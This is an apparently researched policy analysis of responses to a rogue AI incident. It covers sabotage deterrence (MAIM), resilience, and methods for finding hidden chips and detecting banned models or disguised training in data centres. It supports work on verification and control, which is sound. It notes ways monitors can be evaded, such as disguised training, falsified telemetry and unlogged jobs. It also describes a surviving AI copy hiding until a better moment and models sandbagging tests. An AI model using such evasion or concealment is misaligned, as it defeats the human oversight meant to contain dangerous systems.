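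The choice between preventing a return and surviving one depends largely on how bad a single outbreak could be. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a return is 10 per cent a year. The chance of at least one in ten years is then 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. Controls on computing that halved the yearly chance would lower this to 40 per cent. Resilience would leave it at 65 per cent, but if it cut the damage from each outbreak by four-fifths, it would reduce the expected damage more than the controls would. This comparison fails if one outbreak could kill a large part of humanity, because no later success would make up for it. Gruetzemacher's first kind of resilience is meant to rule that out, but he offers only examples of the measures required, and Scher and colleagues' biological case is the hardest for him to answer.

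### Threats of sabotage between states

Another alternative comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It argues that threats can restrain states because they have data centres to lose. Rogue actors such as terrorists may not respond to threats, so the paper recommends that governments keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models out of their reach. It also urges states to stay competitive in AI.

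In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. The sabotage would begin with secretly degrading training runs and, in the extreme, include physical attacks on data centres. They distinguish this from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, because MAIM threatens to disable the project before it succeeds and so can work even if nobody learns who the saboteur was. Their main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They think the threat is credible because frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

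After an incident, a government could use the same threat of sabotage against a rival that it suspected of keeping the banned model, without first needing a treaty or an inspectorate. The ban would also set a clear line that states must not cross, which critics say MAIM lacks. It is easier to define what counts as running a named model than to say when AI research has become too automated, because that automation happens gradually. Detecting a violation would be much harder than defining one, and a saboteur would need good intelligence to avoid attacking a data centre that wasn't running the model.

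Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates in three steps how likely governments are to behave this way, using China and the United States as the example. He gives a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The combined chance is about 25 per cent. A disaster might remove all doubt about the danger, but even raising the first figure to 100 per cent would bring the total to only 36 per cent. The other two steps depend on willingness to risk a war, which a shared disaster might raise or lower.

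Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, considers MAIM both implausible and dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that each side would watch the other with near paranoia. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who hasn't heard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that MAIM would reduce them because states would agree on steps of escalation and talk continually about what they won't tolerate. This is a reasonable argument for preferring MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but a weaker one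 for preferring it to inspections, which could settle some suspicions without an attack.

A more basic problem with using sabotage to prevent a rebuild is that it has to happen before the dangerous model exists. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption that there is a stage of progress outsiders can detect and interrupt, and that interrupting it would forestall the more dangerous system. Once the model exists, destroying a data centre may leave copies elsewhere. A state could keep a copy on a drive and run it on two servers, which would be far too small a target for a strategy built around sites worth billions.

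The surviving AI itself would have little reason to fear any of this. A threat deters only if the target can avoid the punishment by behaving well, and the authorities would delete a surviving copy however it behaved. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience can deter an AI, because sturdy targets and credible containment make a takeover harder to plan. That might hold back a system that is still in use and has something to lose. But he also notes that an AI expecting to be replaced may take significant risks, and a copy hiding from a worldwide ban would be in a worse position. It might wait for a better moment, which officials could mistake for successful deterrence.

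MAIM also conflicts with protecting the weights. Sabotage is easier when laboratories are poorly defended, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI developers. But the weaknesses that allow sabotage can also let a thief, or the AI itself, take the weights. Leaving a laboratory open to foreign sabotage would be reckless if it held the last known copy of a banned model.

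### Riding out the transition

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however the technology develops. The strategy does without the threat of sabotage or any attempt to slow AI down. Frelinger and Mueller think the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, is dangerous because of the belief that the first country to build it will gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage.

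They draw on the Cold War. Mazarr, who makes a similar proposal, argues that nuclear peace rested on the certainty that each side could still strike back after being attacked. By the same logic, a state that could withstand whatever a rival did with AI would have less reason to attack first. He wants the United States and China to gather better intelligence, prepare society to operate through disruption and promise not to sabotage each other's AI. He proposes this because he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly over many steps, producing a series of separate dangers rather than a single moment of conquest.

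Both proposals address conflict between states more directly than the survival of a rogue AI. They could still make one route to a rebuild less likely, since a government that felt secure would have less reason to keep the banned model as a weapon. Mazarr's intelligence network would also look for signs of AI systems escaping control. But he would protect American AI partly by hiding and dispersing its infrastructure, the opposite of gathering chips where inspectors can see them. Hiding data centres from enemy missiles would also make it harder for others to search them for a banned model.

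### The danger of a body that can see and stop everything

An authority with the power to monitor and halt all large-scale computing would know a great deal about what every company, ministry and army was doing, and could cripple any of them. It could misuse that power, or someone else could seize control of it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan connects this concern about liberty with safety. In slides for a World Bank conference, he argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence make society less resilient by concentrating corporate and government power. He regards a free press and the other foundations of democracy as the best defence against catastrophe. He also thinks nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden, presumably because a society shielded from dangerous AI gets no practice with smaller incidents.

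The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic measures could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A serious incident would be evidence that AI is not ordinary, which would make this argument harder to maintain. The worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on AI being ordinary. An older essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, assumes that a global pause could be imposed and still opposes it, arguing that the means of enforcement would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

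An incident would make that worry more serious in one respect. Scher and colleagues intend their halt to end once researchers have a long record of solving the problem of aligning AI with human interests. A ban on one model has no comparable end point, because a copy could survive indefinitely on a forgotten drive. The authority could always say that the danger remained, and nobody could prove otherwise.

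Government powers to restrict AI can be blunt. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and that the company pointed out that the vulnerability behind the order could be reproduced in rival systems. The article concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop the technology. It also acknowledges that if nobody can verify what an AI is capable of, other restraints may not hold either.

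Supporters of controls reply that AI itself could concentrate power. Scher and colleagues warn that using AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression may make extreme concentrations of power possible, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats AI-fuelled concentrations of power as a possible reason for restraint. But this reply justifies fewer controls after an incident than its supporters may suppose, because governments could remove a known rogue AI without accepting every control that might prevent a future superintelligence.

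The danger of these controls depends on their design. Several governments that inspect one another hold less power than a single world authority with its own army, and they can expose one another's abuses. The draft agreement partly does this by having the United States and China verify compliance independently. But its governing council would start with only those two members, and the draft keeps the number small so that the council can act quickly. This protects the two governments from each other better than it protects their own citizens or other countries.

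The alternatives don't avoid the problem entirely. MAIM would give intelligence services standing plans to sabotage foreign industry, and *Against racing to AGI* discusses whether MAIM would help a small group use AI to take over. Even Gruetzemacher's programme needs officials with the authority to cut off networks and electricity, although they would use it rarely and publicly.

### The controls that remain

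Few of these authors would leave computing completely alone. Gruetzemacher's containment plan includes shutdowns, and he would also let governments control how computing is allocated in an emergency. He would have automatic cut-offs disconnect a system by default if someone tampered with them. He also suggests that data centres restart in a "safe mode", running only diagnostic checks until officials have verified that the threat is gone. This could catch a copy of the AI stored at the site before it could run again, without requiring a permanent register of the world's chips. It wouldn't help with servers that the authorities didn't know about.

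Hendrycks and Khoja would keep many more controls, including checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards accepting both, because they think governments won't rush into verification without a strong cause. A rogue AI incident might itself be that cause. The threat of sabotage would then serve mainly to enforce an inspection system much like the one in the draft agreement.

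Frelinger and Mueller reject limits on the pace of AI. Mazarr proposes no general limits on computing, though he would have the United States and China cooperate against particular dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. According to the Knight essay, governments that fail to invest in resilience will be forced into nonproliferation anyway. Most of the measures Gruetzemacher describes would take years to put in place, so a government that started only after an incident would probably need some temporary control of computing.

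## Whether undeclared chips and data centres can be found

Owners can evade any control on computing by not declaring their chips, and anyone sheltering a banned model has a strong reason to do so. Inspecting declared sites therefore works only if officials can also find most of the undeclared ones.

How hard it is to find undeclared chips depends on how many are in one place and who is searching. A secret data centre with tens of thousands of chips is an industrial plant, while a cluster of between 16 and about 1,000 fits in an ordinary office or warehouse. Chips may also be scattered among many owners with one or two each, most of whom have nothing to hide. A government can demand sales records, read electricity meters and enter buildings in its own country, but abroad it depends on satellites, informants and whatever access a rival government allows.

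### Electricity and heat

At 700 watts per H100, clusters of different sizes need the amounts of power below. For comparison, the average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts averaged over the year.

| H100s | Electricity for the chips alone | Comparable consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.2 kilowatts | One home charger for an electric car, or 9 homes |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Two of the fastest roadside car chargers, or about 580 homes |
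| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | About 58,000 homes, a small city |

The rest of the servers and the cooling could roughly double these figures. Sixteen chips would then need about 22 kilowatts, which an office or workshop can draw without attracting the electricity company's attention. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, about as much as 15 portable room heaters give off. A cluster of 1,000 chips might use more electricity than anything else on its street, but a country has thousands of factories, cold stores and hospitals that use similar amounts.

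A site with 100,000 chips needs its own substation and high-voltage lines. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. An owner could bury the lines, but this would take a long time and the digging would show up in satellite images.

Power use becomes a weaker sign of an undeclared data centre as chips become more efficient. Nvidia's B200 draws up to 1,000 watts but does more than twice the work of an H100, so B200s could match 100,000 H100s using about 45 megawatts. That is still as much electricity as the homes of a large town use.

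### Large secret data centres

Satellites can narrow the search for a large data centre to buildings that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Inspectors then have to visit them. Scher and colleagues suggest, for instance, sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. The server racks and cooling equipment would be unmistakable to an inspector inside the building.

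Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are less confident in satellites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, they draw on 18 interviews with experts to examine how one state could satisfy itself that a determined rival had no hidden clusters of thousands of chips. They class satellite images, inspections of suspicious sites and documents from data centre suppliers as merely supplementary, because a state could get round each of them. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because Scher and colleagues rate how much a method helps to find sites, while Baker and colleagues ask whether it could rule out that any remain. After an incident the stricter test matters more, since a single missed site could be enough for a rebuild.

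Baker and colleagues put more trust in what the people involved might reveal. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting the builders, electricians and suppliers' staff who worked on the data centres. If each of the 287 had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^287, or 94 per cent. With three people it would be 3 per cent. Real colleagues don't decide independently, and a state can choose loyal staff and watch them, so 94 per cent is too high. To make reporting more likely, Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Inspectors could also interview staff, who would have to keep a false story consistent. An unusual hiding place can make secrecy harder, because the owner may need specialist contractors who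 then know about it.

Automation makes undeclared data centres harder to find. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a site is for, although someone will probably still have to build and maintain it.

Officials could also check the chain of custody of chips from factory to destruction. Baker and colleagues propose picking chips at random from a register and confirming where each one is and who owns it. If a register listed 15 million chips and a state had secretly moved 100,000 of them, a random sample of 500 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 16 chips were missing, the chance would be about 1 in 1,900. The method also needs a register, and Baker and colleagues concede that chips already sold would be a challenge.

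### Clusters in ordinary buildings

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each signal is for finding clusters of different sizes. The ratings below are for a government searching its own territory. They are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has carried out such a search.

| Signal | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
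| Satellite images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| Electricity use | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Not useful |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Monitoring the black market | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

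Searching for a modest cluster is thus more like police work than arms control. Officials would go through the customer lists of chipmakers, server assemblers and resellers, question the technicians who install cooling, and pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Such undercover deals are hard to carry out in another country without violating its sovereignty, so for searches abroad Scher and colleagues rely more on whistleblowers, who can report what foreign inspectors would not see.

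A government that learns of a suspicious building abroad from records or an informant still needs a way to inspect it. The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member brings credible information to the executive council, which must approve the inspection by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to admit a team that both it and the accuser have accepted. During that time, officials may watch the site and check people and vehicles leaving it.

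Nobody could empty a large site in 24 hours, because a hundred thousand H100s fill 12,500 standard servers. But two servers fit in a van, so finding a small cluster would depend on a close watch around the building and on nobody leaking the accusation while the council deliberated. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, unless the council agrees to change the number. If intelligence services listed 1,000 suspicious offices and warehouses in one country, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all. Challenge inspections can settle a well-founded suspicion about one address, but they are a poor way to search a city. The Chemical Weapons Convention isn't an encouraging precedent either, since no member requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

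### Evidence from chip smuggling

American export controls are the best real-world test of whether sales records can keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the chips still arrive there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

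*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, but in H100-equivalents. Many of the chips were faster than an H100, so Epoch AI's median for computing capacity is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

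Epoch AI combined two calculations. One starts from a dozen cases in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or been diverted, covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of these, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed, drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had most likely detected about a quarter of all smuggled chips. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

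The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips. With a similar calculation for 2025 and an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, its median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The two results are close, which is mildly reassuring, but both depend on guesses with wide ranges. The detection rate matters most. If investigators detected 80 per cent of the smuggling, the true total is 1.25 times what they found, but if they detected 10 per cent, it is ten times as much. Epoch AI acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

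Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia counted the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of only 86,000. Comparing the two records revealed a gap of 50,000 chips, but not where they were. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia was still investigating and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Front companies can also mislead chip manufacturers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used them to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

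Investigators have had some success with other records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

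Smuggling figures probably overstate how hard chips would be to find under a treaty that included China. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, and in 2024 American journalists found dozens of dealers offering them. Those chips have disappeared from American records, but Chinese police could presumably trace many of them if their government wanted them to. The figures are a better guide to how hard chips are to find when the government of the country where they end up won't help.

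### Locating a chip from the delay of its signal

A chip can also help to show where it is. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most about 100*t* kilometres from the server.

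A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A reply after 30 milliseconds proves little, because it only puts the chip within 3,000 kilometres. The chip could be in southern China, or close to the server on a slow network. Measurements from several servers narrow the area.

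Delay gives only a rough measure of distance, because cables take detours and network equipment adds waiting time. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) identifies this imprecision as the main source of error in such methods. It warns that attackers have falsified locations where the timing messages were unprotected. The signature is meant to prevent such falsification. An owner can still delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows as long as the key stays inside the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but hard to falsify, and precise enough for export control.

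CSET's 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five ways of checking where chips are: visiting them, having owners mail them in for inspection, inspecting them by video, using inventory software, and geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a good method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four requirements. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. IAPS estimates that a ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is a small sum for a government.

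Feldgoise also said that pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. The limitations are worse for a search after an incident. An error of 100 kilometres is acceptable for checking whether a chip has left Malaysia, but it would leave officials searching a circle of 31,000 square kilometres, about the area of Belgium. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or storage. A missing reply is still a useful lead, because officials then know which chip to ask about and who last had it.

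Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore may be working for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is even stronger for a model banned in every country, because a ping can confirm that a registered chip is where its owner says but not what it is running.

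Sources disagree about whether the method could be introduced quickly. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says a firmware update would be enough. But owners would still have to install it, as with chip licences. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking rules in a proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia, one of the association's members, had privately told him it could meet them. His account appeared in an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). If Foster is right, the main obstacle for new chips is commercial or political rather than technical.

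### Chips scattered among many owners

None of these methods works well for single chips, and Scher and colleagues rate no signal as useful at that size. Their best idea for small holdings is for a government to buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into a monitored site. It could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. These offers would attract honest owners and people short of money, but not someone who wanted to keep a banned model running.

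If a rogue AI broke into thousands of consumer devices and ran on them, their owners wouldn't know. Baker and colleagues suggest that a network of this size would involve many accomplices, any of whom might talk, which is reasonable for a project run by people, but the AI would have no accomplices. Officials would have to look for its software and network traffic, as they do with other malware, and searching for chips would add almost nothing.

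### What officials could find, and how soon

A large secret data centre is the only one of the three targets that officials could probably find. If they had already mapped the biggest users of electricity, they could list the candidates within days and visit them within weeks. The draft treaty's plan to register the largest clusters on the first day relies on such preparation, since governments are meant to track every domestic cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. If officials started from nothing after an incident, the search would more likely take months. The main doubt is whether they could find a site that a state hides on military land and runs with loyal staff.

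For clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips, the draft's estimate of 10 to 100 days seems possible where the host government cooperates and sellers have kept honest records. Deception makes the search much slower. Megaspeed had been importing chips for about two years before the gap of 50,000 became public. Near the limit of 16 chips, even the draft's estimate is two years, and it covers owners in general, including those who would register willingly. Officials might never find two deliberately hidden servers unless an accomplice talked or the AI's own activity led them there.

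None of the searches that these papers describe could find scattered chips. Governments could expect to find most projects large enough to train a frontier model, but they would have to assume that some undeclared groups of 16 chips were still running.

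## Whether inspectors can tell that a banned model is running

A banned model could also run inside a declared data centre, among thousands of lawful jobs. Inspectors there know where the chips are but still have to find out what the chips are computing, a task known as workload verification. They also need a definition of the banned model that they can apply to what they find.

### Exact weights, derived models or abilities

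A government could ban one exact file of weights, everything derived from that file, or any model with certain abilities. If the rogue AI were Llama 3.1 405B, each ban would cover different things people might do with it.

| Action | Ban on exact weights | Ban on derived models | Ban on abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the file | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Change one weight slightly | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
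| Compress the weights to one byte each | Does not apply | Applies | Applies if the abilities survive |
| Average the weights with another model's | Does not apply | Applies, unless the law sets a minimum share | Applies if the abilities survive |
| Train a new model on its answers | Does not apply | Applies only if imitation counts as derivation | Applies if the imitation is good enough |
| Build an equally able model independently | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |

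Distillation is the hardest case for a ban on derived models. A developer trains a new model on the banned model's answers to a large number of questions. The new model contains none of the old weights, but it may have learnt much of the old behaviour, possibly including whatever led to the ban.

A ban on abilities would cover the imitation, but also competitors' models that had never harmed anyone, and inspectors would have to test every model they found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of such tests as still in its early stages. A model might also do badly in a test on purpose, which the Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, lists among the open-ended challenges. And a rogue AI may be dangerous because of what it tends to do, while a well-behaved model can have the same abilities.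 A ban on derived models that explicitly includes imitation therefore seems the most practical choice, although no single check could enforce it.

### Telling training from inference

Most experiments so far have tested whether an outsider can tell that chips are training a model, because proposals such as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restrict training but allow existing AI services to keep running.

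Training and inference load a chip differently. In inference, the chip only runs the model forwards, from input to output. In training, it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. Power dips briefly during the update, because the chip is mostly moving data in and out of memory. In a large training run, thousands of chips also alternate together between calculating and exchanging results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second.

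In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and, over five rounds, alternated between devising ways to disguise training and improving their detector. The method doesn't slow the chips down, but the readings pass through the operator's software, so the operator could falsify them unless the chip has security features that prevent it.

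External sensors avoid that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and another 680 of disguised training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same type of chip and probe but fitted the detector only to recordings of the declared work, so it raises an alarm at anything else. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a much simpler setup, with one meter measuring a whole data centre's power at least twice a second.

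| Experiment | Result for undisguised training | Result for the hardest disguise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, nine GPU types | 98.2 per cent of all work classified correctly | 43 to 87 per cent detected | 3.06 per cent |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, one H200 | 97 per cent of all work classified correctly | 48 to 88 per cent detected, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule | Counted among the 3 per cent of errors |
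| Kimpson, one H200 | At least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows detected | At least 99.9 per cent detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site | At least 96 per cent of runs detected within five minutes | 27 per cent of five-minute windows, but 87 per cent of runs over a day | 1 per cent per window, 0.1 per cent per day-long run |

The detection rates are impressive, but false alarms would be a serious problem at scale. If 100,000 chips were all running inference, a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at each check. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only after several suspicious windows, but one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would still mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. We can also infer little about a busy site from that rate, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

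Even imperfect monitoring would slow a secret training project. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that worked best against their detector required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. But no one has yet tried these detectors on a real cluster of frontier size. Kimpson and colleagues used a model with only 168 million weights and disguises not adapted to the detector. A state hiding a training run would presumably study the detector first.

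After an incident, these methods could help inspectors catch someone training a new system with the old flaw or post-training a relative of the banned model. They would be little help in finding a surviving copy, because running it looks much like running any other model. Kimpson's approach is a partial exception. When the reference recordings left out one phase of the declared work, the monitor flagged every window of that phase, so a banned model with an unusual design might well set off an alarm. But Kimpson didn't test hidden inference. A post-trained version of an approved model would carry out the same sequence of operations as the original, so its power use would probably look almost identical.

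Inspectors would also have to supervise the reference recordings, because Kimpson found that if the operator runs training during the recording, the monitor can later raise no alarms about hidden training. Each kind of lawful work needs its own recording, which would be laborious at a cloud site with thousands of customers.

Inspectors could also examine network traffic. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, vetted by both sides, that would intercept the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on this traffic especially promising, but like the draft agreement's slow cables, such limits would hinder only training. A tap on the site's outside connection might reveal a model's weights arriving, since the file is large (810 gigabytes for Llama). But sites receive large files for many lawful reasons, and someone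 could carry the weights in on a drive.

### Recomputing a random sample of jobs

Inspectors can check which model a site is running by repeating some of its work. For every job, the operator records the model, the input, the settings and the output. It then gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each record, a short string that reveals nothing about the record but would no longer match it if anyone changed the record. The inspectors pick jobs at random, the operator opens those records in a secure place, and the inspectors run the jobs again with the approved model. If the results differ too much, the operator must explain why.

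Suppose a share *f* of jobs is illicit and inspectors check *n* jobs at random. Each checked job is lawful with probability 1 − *f*, so all *n* are lawful with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one illicit job is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a rogue AI were rebuilt, *f* could be very small. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s runs models of Llama's size on groups of 16 chips, and a job is one group's work for one day. The site then logs 6,250 jobs a day, and a single banned copy is one of them, or 0.016 per cent. The table compares that case with two larger shares.

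| Illicit share of jobs | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 63 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 2,995 |
| 0.016 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 15 per cent | 80 per cent | About 18,700 |

Inspectors would easily catch a site that secretly used 1 per cent of its capacity to run the banned model. A single copy would be much harder to catch, but repeated checks improve the odds. If inspectors checked 500 jobs a day, they would have an 8 per cent chance of catching the copy on any one day and a 91 per cent chance over 30 days, provided that it ran throughout. A copy that ran for only one day would probably escape detection.

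The formula assumes that each recomputation gives the right answer. If inspectors recognise an illicit job only half the time, the effective share falls from *f* to *f*/2, and 299 checks at an illicit share of 1 per cent have a 78 per cent chance of catching the operator instead of 95 per cent. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, 500 checks a day would also cast suspicion on about five honest jobs. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would need ways to spot records designed to make the recomputation give the wrong answer, which they list as an open research problem.

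The more important assumption is that the log contains every job. If the operator runs the banned model without logging it, inspectors can't find it by checking logged jobs, however many they check.

### Comparing outputs with an approved model

Repeating a job can produce a different output, even with the same model and the same input. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which varies with the hardware and with how busy the server is. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though its software was set to choose the most likely token every time.

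*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to tell this harmless variation from a real discrepancy. A language model scores every possible next token. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an inspector with the same seed and model should nearly always get the same token. In the experiments, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly.

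When the tokens differ, the inspector calculates how far the total for the operator's token falls below the inspector's highest total. If the highest total is 9.2 and the operator's token has a total of 9.1, the gap of 0.1 could easily come from rounding. If the operator's token has a total of 4.0, the gap is 5.2, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

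Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models with 8 and 30 billion weights, using H200 and A100 chips and about a million tokens per configuration. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, they could distinguish a version compressed to four bits per weight from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The smallest changes remained hard to detect in the larger Qwen model when the unaltered model was run on different kinds of chip. A variant of the method compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit version, but the operator has to save those records while the model runs.

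An entirely different model should be even easier to detect than a compressed copy of the right one, although the experiments concentrated on subtle faults. If a whole job used the wrong model, inspectors would need only a few thousand tokens from it, so checking a sample of 500 jobs a day would take little computing power. A mismatch doesn't prove bad faith, though. Karvonen and colleagues cite evaluations in which some companies hosting the Chinese model Kimi K2 matched the reference version's use of tools only 61 to 72 per cent of the time.

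A match shows that the approved model could have produced the logged output from the logged input. With a shared seed, it shows that the model very probably did. But it doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, because an operator could answer every customer with the approved model and run the banned one alongside it.

### Ruling out work that nobody logged

Inspectors can look for unlogged work by checking whether the declared jobs account for all the computing a site could have done. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. If the declared jobs used nearly all the available chip-hours, too few were left for a large violation.

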